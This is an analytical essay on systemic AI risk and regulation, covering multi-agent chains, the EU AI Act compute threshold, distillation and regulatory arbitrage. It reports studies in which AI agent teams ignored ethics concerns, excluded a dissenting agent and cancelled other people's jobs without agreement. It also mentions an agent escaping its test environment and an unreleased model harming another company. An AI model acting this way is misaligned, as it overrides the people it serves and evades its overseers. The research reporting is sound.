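The comparison with banks has limits. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that when a car maker or a laundry fails, its competitors usually gain customers, whereas a failing bank weakens other banks because they lend to and trade with one another. Most AI products are more like laundries. If one spam filter stops working, the others keep working and people switch to them. Contagion like the one that destroyed banks in 2008 requires close links between firms, which most low-risk AI systems don't have yet.

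Businesses can also choose between suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Chinese developers, and many of the Chinese models are free to download and run on private computers. In the hiring example, if the ten employers used three tools between them and the tools' errors were independent, the chance that every employer rejected the suitable applicant would fall from 20% to 0.8%.

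But the errors have to be independent. Using different suppliers protects well against an outage or a faulty update, since one company's servers can fail while another's keep running, but less well against a misconception that most language models have picked up from similar training data.

Human checks can limit the damage further. If reviewers caught 90% of errors, only 100 of the 1,000 wrong decisions caused by a fault would get through. That assumes the reviewers keep paying attention, and Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will start to approve whatever the AI suggests. A reviewer who has approved a reliable system's output for two years may be least alert when it fails. Human review also can't help much with petrol prices, because each change looks reasonable on its own.

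Uniformity also has an advantage, because one update to a shared model can fix every product that uses it. OpenAI's update to ChatGPT's replies about suicide and self-harm is an example. Independent chatbots would each have needed a separate fix, and some developers would not have made one.

The danger depends on how alike the systems are, how quickly someone can fix a shared fault and whether people can do without the systems in the meantime. A regulator would need to know which products share a model, but the AI Act doesn't require the makers of minimal-risk systems to tell it. Their customers may not know either. A clinic could pay for two transcription services as a precaution and discover only when both stop working that they run on the same model.

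## What changes when AI agents pass work to one another?

AI agents can pass one another tasks, files or the right to use an account, so one agent's mistake can end up in the next agent's work. The clinic's two transcription services fail together for a different reason. They run on the same model, but neither gives the other work.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how four agents could produce a report on a company's finances for an investor.

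| Agent | What it can do | Its part in the report |
|---|---|---|
| A | Delegate to other agents | Takes the request, splits it up and writes the final summary |
| B | Search the web | Finds market news and company filings |
| C | Read documents | Extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings |
| D | Run code | Works out trends from C's figures and the market news |

None of the four agents could write the report alone. The investor deals only with Agent A and may not know that the others exist. One firm may run all four, or each may belong to a different firm, since shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent help agents find one another's skills and exchange tasks. Reed and colleagues point out that a user sets an agent's goal but the agent chooses the means, which can include recruiting other agents. An official who examined this chain in March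 might find that another agent had replaced Agent B by April.

### Small errors multiply

If each step in a chain works with probability r, and every step has to work, a chain of n steps works with probability r^n. At 99% per step, a 50-step chain succeeds about 61% of the time.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
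| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A short test can hardly distinguish the last two rows, because a step that is 99% reliable gets through 100 trials without a failure more than a third of the time.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. It also applies to a single agent working through a long task. Delegation adds another problem, because the next agent usually receives a result without the working behind it. If Agent C misreads one year's revenue, Agent D will calculate the wrong trend without making any mistake of its own, and Agent A will explain that trend in clear prose. Undetected errors like this matter most. If C instead cannot open the filing and stops, the investor gets no report and tries again.

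*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small experiment on how information is lost when text is repeatedly rewritten. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as a humorous one, and tried to answer the questions from the latest version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining facts each time. GPT-3.5 was far weaker than today's models, and a humorous rewrite may reasonably leave details out, so the rate of loss is weak evidence about current agents.

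### Harmless permissions combine

Suppose Agent B can search the public web but holds no private data, while Agent C can read an investor's confidential files but cannot send anything outside the firm. Each would pass a privacy test on its own. If Agent A copies an unpublished figure from C into a search request for B, the figure leaves the firm, although no agent has exceeded its permissions.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists leaks of this kind, along with collusion and cascading failures, among the hazards that safety tests of single agents cannot predict. Testing every combination is also impractical. Four agents form only six pairs, but 100 agents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The firm that controls Agent A could still easily prevent this leak by forbidding A to put C's output into B's searches, but only if someone had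 considered the route the data takes as well as the individual agents.

### Responsibility falls between providers

Suppose four firms supply the four agents and the investor loses money because of C's misreading. The firm behind C may answer that it instructed customers to check important figures. The firm behind D can show that its calculation was correct. The firm behind A sold a tool that delegates and summarises, and the tool did both. Each firm can say that it did its part properly, so the investor may have nobody to hold responsible.

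AI agents can also leave problems to one another, even if one firm runs them all. Social psychologists call this "diffusion of responsibility" when it happens in groups of people, and researchers have measured a comparable effect in teams of AI agents.

### Teams that did worse than one agent

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, as the petrol stations' pricing programs seem to have done.

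Several experiments in 2026 examined agents that were supposed to cooperate. The researchers gave the same job to a single agent and to a team built on the same model, so that any differences would come from the teamwork. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 12 jobs. Ten were consulting proposals based on real American enforcement cases, such as advice to a regional bank that wanted higher profits, and two were software projects. The researchers ran each consulting job 15 times and each software job 50 times.

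With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. An AI grader scored the teams' proposals 2.9 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.3 points lower after the researchers removed the cases where an agent refused the job. Human raters who judged 74 proposals also rated the teams' work less ethical. The transcripts suggest this happened because agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics, and when another agent raised a concern by email, they ignored it and later stopped including that agent. The researchers also tried 90 team structures with 3 to 16 agents, and the structure made little difference.

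The choice of model mattered much more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consulting jobs and in one software project, but stayed the same size in the other software project. The GPT models showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues claim only that a single agent's good behaviour sometimes does not carry over to a team.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied the two software projects more closely, with a project manager and eight coding agents. In one project, the team had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, sending one home costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Meeting the 95% target meant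 catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which costs at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In the other project, they had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly false.

The table shows how much the safety score changed when the team replaced a single agent. The researchers ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

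| Model | Sepsis program (percentage points) | News recommender (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |

A drop of 59 points means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had the largest gap on one project and the smallest on the other, so an inspector could not have predicted one result from the other. The sepsis gap had nearly closed with Opus 4.5 in the earlier study but was large again with these newer models, although the two studies organised their teams differently.

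Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. When the researchers controlled for these behaviours, the single agent's average lead in the sepsis project fell from 24 points to 4. The behaviours explained the gap less well in the news project.

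In these controlled tests, the same model made safer choices when it worked alone, but the tests have limits. The researchers designed jobs in which safety and business goals conflicted, and in the later study they tested only Anthropic's models. The sepsis score counts only missed cases, so a program that treated everybody would get a perfect score. None of the agents had passed an official test.

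All these agents were doing legitimate work. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite research showing that people can combine several safe models to do harmful tasks that no single one can do reliably.

### Agents that work for different people

Agents that work for different people may also have to share something. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with teams in which each person had an agent. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, usually 20 times per arrangement.

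In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent built on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, while a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30%. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without agreement, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

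In another set of scenarios, 17 to 52 agents, each acting for one caller to a fully booked clinic, tried to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and new times for the patients they displaced. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 team managed this for 70% of patients, against 85% for a single agent. Missing information explained only part of the gap. In 80% of the cases the team missed, one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end, but none of them made the booking in time.

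These failures are closer to harm than a badly written report is, because a patient who needs care today gets an appointment next week. They were fairly easy to reduce. When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 team's success across all the clinic scenarios rose from about 70% to 95%. The single agent succeeded in 84%, but it did not get the extra instructions.

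Other experiments plant harmful agents in a group. *WolfSociety* (2026) simulated financial societies and found that larger groups collapsed at a smaller share of harmful agents, although the number needed to cause collapse still rose. Hammond and colleagues describe a simulation of up to a million agents in which one manipulated image spread through the whole network in a few steps. If the number of affected agents doubled each round, it would reach a million in 20 rounds. These results concern how harm spreads once a bad agent is present, so they are weaker evidence about groups whose members all behave well individually.

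### Checkers and short chains

Additional agents could also check the work. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the errors at each step of the 50-step chain. Each step is then 99.9% reliable, and the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time instead of 61%. If the checker catches only 30%, because it runs on the same model as the agents it checks and tends to make the same mistakes, the chain succeeds about 70% of the time.

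Srinivasan and colleagues tried having agents review one another's work, having the manager review everything, and adding separate reviewers, but none of these reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. Shen and colleagues found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

A different arrangement did work, in which the project manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the job and one coding agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams' safety scores back to the single agent's level on the sepsis project, and to within a few points of it on the news project for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. Extra agents can help, but adding reviewers is not enough if no agent is responsible for the whole program.

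A second objection is that most real chains are short and run by a single firm. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare and mostly worked in tightly controlled places such as automated warehouses. Agents have spread since then. Coding tools now include teams of agents that share a task list, and Paliskara and colleagues note that many agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. There seem to be no public figures on how long deployed chains usually are or how many cross company boundaries.

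If most chains do each belong to a single firm, that firm can test the whole chain and set its rules, a regulator knows whom to question, and disputes between providers would be uncommon. But responsibility can still diffuse among agents within one firm. Every team that Srinivasan and colleagues studied had one operator and one model, and nine agents were enough to produce the gap.

### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

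Groups of agents might also become dangerous because they are very capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people can routinely do, and most safety research assumes it would first appear as a single model. Tomašev and colleagues argue that it may instead first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents with complementary skills.

Tomašev and colleagues argue, largely on economic grounds, that general ability could emerge from a network of specialised agents. The most advanced model costs too much for most tasks, so firms use cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. As connecting agents becomes easier, the network can take on more kinds of work. General ability might grow gradually, or it might arrive suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. Agents could even manage without a central coordinator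 by borrowing skills from one another. No single developer would be able to test the resulting network before release, and people might not immediately recognise that it had become generally capable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve a wide range of tasks that no member can solve alone.

They report no experiment that tests this hypothesis. Part of their argument is also out of date. In December 2025, they noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours. The strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so general ability may well appear in a single model first. The cost argument still holds, because firms will keep using cheap agents for work those agents can do.

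The hypothesis matters for triage because the EU AI Act's compute threshold applies to one model at a time. Ten models each trained with a tenth of the threshold compute would all fall below it, whatever they could do together, and the Commission would need another reason to designate any of them.

### How better communication can change a group

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues argue in *Institutional AI* (2026) that agents that behave well alone can gradually begin to collude through repeated contact, and that audits of single agents would not detect the change. This part of their argument is mostly theoretical, though the pricing experiments are consistent with it.

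In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) models mathematically how a group can change although its members do not. In his model, two agents meet and each chooses to go or to defer. If both go, each loses 1 point. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Self-interested agents that cannot tell whose turn it is can do no better than toss a coin, which gives them 2.5 on average. They can do better if each can see a rough record of how the other usually behaves. Other agents then tend to defer to an agent that has often gone, so it goes again and its role becomes more fixed.

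Whether such roles take hold depends on the product of four factors:

- how long an agent's record lasts
- how well agents interpret what they observe
- how clearly the record reaches other agents
- how strong the shared conventions are

Differences between agents fade when the product is below 1 and reinforce themselves when it is above 1. Suppose the product is 0.8 and the platform's operator makes the records 30% clearer. The product rises to 1.04 and roles begin to form, but testing each agent's abilities before and after the upgrade would give the same result, because those abilities haven't changed. Depending on the conventions in use, roles may appear one after another or all at once without warning. Puelma Touzel also derives a statistical signal that an operator could monitor while the product is still below 1.

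He tested the mathematics in simulations of up to 2,500 very simple agents, none of which were language models. Nobody has yet shown that real AI agents have such a threshold.

Experiments support the weaker claim that communication alone can change what a group does. In the computing budget scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues also tested teams whose members could not send messages. The Opus 5 team achieved 7% of the best possible result without messages and 30% with them. In the clinic, where agents could already read shared notes, adding messages lowered the Opus 5 team's success rate from 81% to about 70%. The model was the same in each comparison, so no one could have predicted either change by testing Opus 5 alone.

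### Rating a group of agents

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) presents one of the few methods for sorting agents by risk, a voluntary tool for organisations that build their own agents. An assessor gives an agent 1, 2 or 3 points on each of 12 dimensions, such as how much human supervision it has, how sensitive its data is and whether its actions can be undone. An agent is high-risk if it scores 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous. Otherwise, it is medium-risk if it scores 2 on any dimension and low-risk if it scores 1 on all of them.

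A group of agents takes the highest tier among its members. This makes sense when one agent in a chain is dangerous, since the others can spread its effects. But if every agent is rated low, the group is rated low too, because the rule adds nothing for the links between agents.

Suppose a town council uses three agents to handle public reports about its streets. The first sorts the reports by topic, the second summarises them, and the third suggests an order for repairs. A staff member approves every step, the data is public, and ordinary software passes the results along, so no agent supervises another. A resident reports a sparking cable beside a pothole. The first agent files the report under potholes, the second leaves the cable out of its summary, and the third puts the repair at the bottom of the list. If three departments each rated their own agent as a separate tool, all three would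 be rated low-risk, and so would the group.

The framework partly protects against this. An agent that supervises others gets at least 2 points on one dimension, which makes the group at least medium-risk. An agent that controls a fleet gets 3. Another dimension gives 2 points for "chained workflows with potential domino effects", so an assessor who knew how the three agents fitted together should rate them as medium-risk. This protection can fail if the assessor sees only one agent, which is likely if the others belong to another department or firm. The rule also cannot raise a group of medium-risk agents to high-risk.

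Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different people may score the same agent differently, and their own examples show the problem. Their scoring guide gives 3 points for full authority to carry out transactions, but they give agents that execute purchases and payments 1 point on that dimension, which leaves these agents in the medium tier. Liu and colleagues plan to cover multi-agent systems more fully in a later version.

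### How the law treats agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents or chains, so it classifies an agent by its use, like any other AI system. An agent that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, while the provider of one that plans trips and pays for them has few duties, however freely the agent acts. A provider that sold the investor's four agents as one product would presumably have to classify that product as a whole, whereas four firms selling them separately would each classify their own.

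The Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the developer's instructions, provide competent human oversight, keep logs and suspend use if they have reason to suspect a danger. Reed and colleagues doubt that such oversight will work well for agents. A supervisor needs to know why a system acted as it did, and agents cannot reliably explain their actions. An agent's behaviour can also change as it interacts with other systems, so an assessment made before sale may be inaccurate a few months later.

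The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them. That information is necessarily generic, because a developer can describe known biases in its training data but cannot predict the risks of an agent that a bank in Frankfurt will build on the model next year.

Britain has no general AI law and leaves agents to its existing regulators. Reed and colleagues compare three of them.

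| Regulator | What it oversees | How its rules treat an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Personal data | The organisation that decides to use the agent answers for what the agent does with the data |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Financial firms | The firm must achieve set outcomes, and named senior managers can be personally responsible |
| Ofcom | Online platforms, among other things | The platform must assess and reduce the risk that users see illegal or harmful content |

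Data protection law is clearest on who is responsible when a system acts autonomously. The Dutch tax authority once argued that it had not discriminated against benefit claimants, because its scoring system had marked them as suspected fraudsters and no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence. Britain's rules come from the same EU regulation, so an organisation there probably could not blame its agent either.

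The position in finance is less settled. The FCA's Mills Review (2026) warned that when AI makes decisions, the regulator may not be able to identify who was responsible in practice. It left the question to future reform of liability law. A British parliamentary committee has also recommended AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026, because existing financial stability tools focus on human failures rather than failures that arise between agents.

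Ofcom's powers depend on where in a chain the harm occurs. When sexual images made by the chatbot Grok spread on X, Ofcom could investigate whether X had dealt with the risk that its users would see illegal images, but not how the separate Grok service created them. Reed and colleagues ask what would happen if a company told an agent to promote its business, and the agent then prompted the platform's own AI to write the posts. The British law covers content that a user generates, and it is unclear who the user would be.

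Guidance has not caught up with these changes. When an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in July 2026, the ICO's published AI guidance still covered only systems that predate generative AI. All the regulators that Reed and colleagues reviewed had got no further than research papers or consultations on autonomous AI.

These rules generally put most of the responsibility on the organisation at the end of the supply chain. That gives a victim somebody to pursue, but a small firm can then be liable for faults in an agent that it did not build and cannot inspect. Reed and colleagues think that responsibility should also reach the developers and integrators who helped to create the risk. They also point out that the present rules can discourage firms from watching their agents closely, because a firm that records little can more easily claim that it did not know about a problem. If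 detailed monitoring shows that a firm did know, that evidence may expose it under financial, data protection and AI law at once.

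## Does strict regulation push risk into the unexamined group?

Firms can adapt to the law by keeping few records, so that they can deny knowing about a problem. They can also adapt to AI rules by changing what they build, how they describe it or whether they sell it. Any of these changes can take a system out of a regulator's reach, even if every official and firm applies the categories correctly.

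### Goodhart's boundary problem

In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, the economist Charles Goodhart (2008) argues that a rule that really constrains financial firms puts them at a disadvantage to competitors just outside it. The rule lowers the firms' profits, so customers and investors find better returns elsewhere, and the firms set up businesses of their own outside the rule. Banks did this before 2007 with the investment vehicles that were among the first casualties of the financial crisis. Goodhart develops the argument in an appendix to the report by Brunnermeier and colleagues, which he co-wrote.

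Goodhart's main example is an old proposal to protect only "narrow banks", which would hold nothing but safe assets. These banks would earn little and pay low interest, so in good times savers would put their money elsewhere. In a panic, savers would rush back to the protected banks, and the unprotected firms would have to sell assets quickly, which would deepen the crisis.

The part of the argument about panics applies less well to AI. After a scandal, users might leave small chatbot makers for the largest providers within days, but that would not force the small makers to do anything dangerous. The rest of the argument applies wherever following a rule costs money and a cheaper alternative falls outside the rule.

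Regulators could remove the boundary by regulating everybody or nobody, but Goodhart thinks neither is feasible. He also doubts that they could cut unregulated firms off from the regulated firms that serve them, because hedge funds, for example, could set up their own central institution. AI companies already have a similar option, since a product maker that does not want to depend on a regulated provider can download and run a free model. Goodhart adds that if regulated firms are not trying to get around a rule, the rule may be ineffective.

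### Mortgages that moved outside the banks

The best measurement of such movement comes from American home loans. Shadow banks are lenders that do not take deposits, so most bank rules do not apply to them, though other laws do. Their share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, while regulators tightened the rules for banks. Online lending also improved in those years, so the growth alone does not show that regulation caused it.

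Greg Buchak, Gregor Matvos and colleagues separated the two causes in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2018). They studied four burdens on banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over past mortgages, and a change of supervisor after the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision. Each burden affected some banks, and therefore some places, more than others, so they compared how lending changed in heavily and lightly affected places. If, for example, bank lending fell by 25% in heavily affected places and by 10% elsewhere, the 15-point difference would be an estimate of the burden's effect, provided that lending would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both.

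In all four comparisons, banks lent less where the burden was heavier, and shadow banks partly filled the gap. The economists then built a model of the mortgage market and estimated that regulation caused about 60% of the growth in shadow banks' market share and technology about 30%. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, so they are less certain than the comparisons between places.

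The study measures where the lending went, not how dangerous it was. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, found that shadow banks replaced banks in loans that are easy to sell on, but were much less able to do so in loans that a lender has to keep and finance itself. Seru (2019), a co-author of both papers, concludes that anyone analysing a banking rule has to examine its effects on banks and shadow banks together.

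An AI firm has a reason to move into the unexamined group when complying costs more than moving, after allowing for anything it gains from being regulated. A leading developer would have to train a weaker model to get below a compute threshold, while the maker of a hiring tool might be able to move by rewriting a web page.

### Staying under the compute threshold

A training run that just reaches the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. If the extra duties above the threshold cost $3 million per model, they would add about 21% to that training bill but only 0.3% to a $1 billion bill. Mid-sized developers would therefore have the strongest reason to stop just short of the threshold, while the largest would have almost none.

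Frontier developers seem to treat the threshold as something they pass on the way to a better model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by mid-2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months.

The claim that mid-sized developers avoid the threshold is so far only an argument. If avoidance were common, models would cluster just below 10^25 operations, with few just above, as Brunnermeier and colleagues expect wherever a rule starts at a certain size. There seems to be no published test for this pattern in AI, and a good one would be hard to run because developers seldom publish their training computation. An outside estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two cannot separate a model at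 0.9 × 10^25 from one at 1.5 × 10^25. Developers must notify the Commission of models above the threshold, but not of models just below it.

This kind of avoidance might even be welcome. Goodhart suggests offering large hedge funds a choice between shrinking and accepting supervision, and says it would be "all to the good" if most chose to shrink, because the aim is to have funds small enough to fail safely. Similarly, if a developer avoids the EU's duties by training a less capable model, the threshold has arguably served its purpose. That reasoning holds only if a model trained with less computation is less capable.

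### Distillation and computation after training

Distillation weakens that connection. A developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's skill at a fraction of the cost. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), together with smaller models trained on 800,000 examples that R1 had produced. On a 30-question mathematics competition, R1 scored about 80%, and a distilled model one-twentieth of its size scored about 73%. The gap would probably be wider on broader tasks, because small models are usually worse at recalling facts and competition mathematics requires little of that.

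The computation involved can be tiny. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing open model further on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about 7 chip-hours, a millionth of what it takes to reach the threshold. The Act's preamble counts further training and the generation of artificial training data towards a model's total, but this makes little difference when they use so little computation.

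A proposed rule for modified models would not catch this either. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the AI Office proposed in 2025 that anyone who uses more than a third of 10^25 operations to modify a model should count as the provider of a model with systemic risk. The AI Office assumed that no existing modification came near that threshold. *s1* used roughly 330,000 times fewer operations for its training than the threshold.

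Developers can also improve a model's results after training by running more computation each time someone uses it. Muennighoff and colleagues did this by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to finish early, which made it continue reasoning. Its score on the same kind of competition rose from 50% to 57% without further training.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect if somebody can check the answers. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. The user pays for this computation, and none of it counts towards the threshold. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

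Measurements show that capability can grow below the threshold, but there is no evidence that developers adopted these methods to avoid regulation. Small models are cheaper to run and longer reasoning gives better answers, so developers would want both even without the AI Act. Buchak and colleagues could separate the effect of technology from that of regulation because bank rules affected some places more than others. The EU threshold has applied to every developer selling in the EU since the same date, so no similar comparison is possible. Whatever the developers' motives, the result for the regulator is the same, since some models below the threshold can now do what once took a model above it.

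### The Commission's unrevised number

The Act has a provision for this problem. Article 51, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do so without a new law.

The Commission has been considering a revision for more than a year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, together with a way for developers to contest their classification. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year included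 the threshold review in February 2026, but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. By April the Commission had not committed to a change. Enforcement began in August with the threshold at 10^25, and no revision seems to have followed.

Black and Baldwin warned in 2010 that regulators who cannot adapt will apply "yesterday's controls to today's problems". It is not obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower its threshold. Training runs keep getting larger, so a higher threshold may be needed to single out the most advanced models. But distillation and longer reasoning make small models more capable, which is a reason to lower it. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, many mid-sized developers would no longer have the extra duties, and the models that gain most from distillation would fall further below it.

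The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the reliance on a single quantity as a departure from the Act's original approach, which was technology-neutral and based on context. The Act does let the European Commission use other criteria to designate a model below the threshold. The Commission lists capability tests, the number of users, how easily the model scales and the tools it can reach, and says it could add more thresholds. A distilled model with 50 million users could therefore come under the extra duties, but an official would first have to notice it and argue for designating it.

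### Models kept inside the company

A developer can also postpone most of the Act's duties for a powerful model by using it only for its own research, because those duties start at release. The developer can still benefit from the model, but it gives up the revenue from selling it.

Here there is at least an example, since the model that OpenAI chiefly blamed for the Hugging Face break-in harmed another company without having been released. The AI Office is also paying attention to internal use. At a meeting on 16 November, according to Uuk, it presented a review of technical developments that covered the automation of AI research, much of which developers would do with models inside their own companies.

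The example shows that unreleased models can be dangerous, but not that regulation keeps them unreleased. Companies hold models back because testing is unfinished, because running them is expensive, or because rivals could distil a model as soon as they can query it. Outsiders cannot tell how much the law contributes to these decisions. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If that power also covers models that developers never mean to release, the gap may be narrower than it looks, because keeping a model in-house would avoid less scrutiny.

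### Products redesigned or renamed

In response to the high-risk duties, the maker of a CV-ranking tool could remove the ranking and sell software that only puts CVs into a standard format, which would make the product safer as well as exempt. It could keep the ranking and call it a "reading order", which would be evasion. Or it could withdraw the product, after which recruiters might paste the CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five. The Act would then treat the employer as the provider of a high-risk system, but an inspector would struggle to find out. This last response most resembles what happened with mortgages, because the activity continues in a less regulated place.

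No data on this exist for the EU yet, because the duties for listed uses have not started. Firms also cannot yet tell exactly which uses will count as high-risk. The Commission's consultation on its draft guidelines for high-risk classification closed only on 23 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and Marcelin counts one published technical standard for the high-risk rules by October. Firms may first respond by changing when they launch systems, rather than by moving into the unexamined group. Older systems lose their exemption only when someone significantly modifies them, so a maker has a reason to launch early and then change as little as possible, even if a change would make the product safer.

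Firms can also try to change which systems the strict rules cover, as the French and German governments did on their companies' behalf. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argues that industry lobbying produced the broad exceptions that let providers exempt a listed system. Her argument does not show how many providers will use them.

One real example comes from American medical device regulation. In July 2025 the FDA warned Whoop, which makes a fitness wristband, that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised medical device, although the company presented it as a wellness tool. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its wellness policy so that some wearables may estimate blood pressure without review. Whoop's description of the feature mattered from the start, and the FDA later moved the boundary of what it reviews towards that description.

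### Firms that choose regulation

Apple took the opposite route and in September 2025 obtained FDA clearance for a watch feature that warns wearers of possible high blood pressure. Clearance takes time and money, but it lets a company make a medical claim that buyers have reason to believe. Goodhart's appendix allows for this exception. Regulation can raise profits by giving customers confidence in a product or, less usefully for the public, by keeping new competitors out.

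Some AI companies have also accepted rules before they had to. The European Commission's voluntary AI Pact invites companies to meet the Act's main obligations early, and more than 100 had signed its pledges by September 2024. Most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, though Meta refused. These signatures are weaker evidence than Apple's clearance, because a pledge is easy to make and the code mostly describes ways to meet duties that signatories already had.

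Mild enforcement also gives firms less reason to leave the regulated group. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office plans to use its formal powers when technical discussions with companies fall short. If few developers are trying to escape the rules for models, the reason may be that the rules are reasonable or that they have not yet cost anyone much. The first fines and the first full year of high-risk duties would help distinguish these explanations.

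## Why might a regulator fail to notice the build-up?

Fines and inspection reports cover only the firms that officials chose to examine. If officials look for trouble only where they expect it, they will find it only there, and these records can seem to confirm a wrong expectation for years.

### Selective labels

Computer scientists call this problem selective labels. A label is the outcome somebody wants to predict, such as whether a system has a serious fault. Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem in 2017 using the example of bail, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) also uses. A judge can learn how defendants behave on bail only from those released, because a defendant in jail has no chance to miss a court date.

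Medical statisticians had already described something similar in the 1980s. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be biased if only some patients, usually those who already look ill, go on to the definitive examination. Doctors call this verification bias. An AI regulator is in much the same position. Jailing a defendant prevents the outcome the judge wants to know about, but a faulty AI system that nobody inspects still does its damage, and nobody records it.

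*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) expresses the problem in one line:

recorded outcome = Z × true outcome

Z is 1 if somebody examined the case and 0 if nobody did. If a true outcome of 1 means a serious fault, a recorded outcome of 0 can mean either that the system is sound or that nobody checked it.

Suppose a regulator oversees 5,000 AI systems and can inspect 100 a year. It scores hiring tools as high-risk and homework apps as low-risk. The scores are wrong, because homework apps are twice as likely to have a serious fault. Inspectors find every fault in the systems they visit.

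| | Hiring tools (scored high) | Homework apps (scored low) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| True share with a serious fault | 10% | 20% |
| True number of faulty systems | 100 | 800 |
| Inspections | 90 | 10 |
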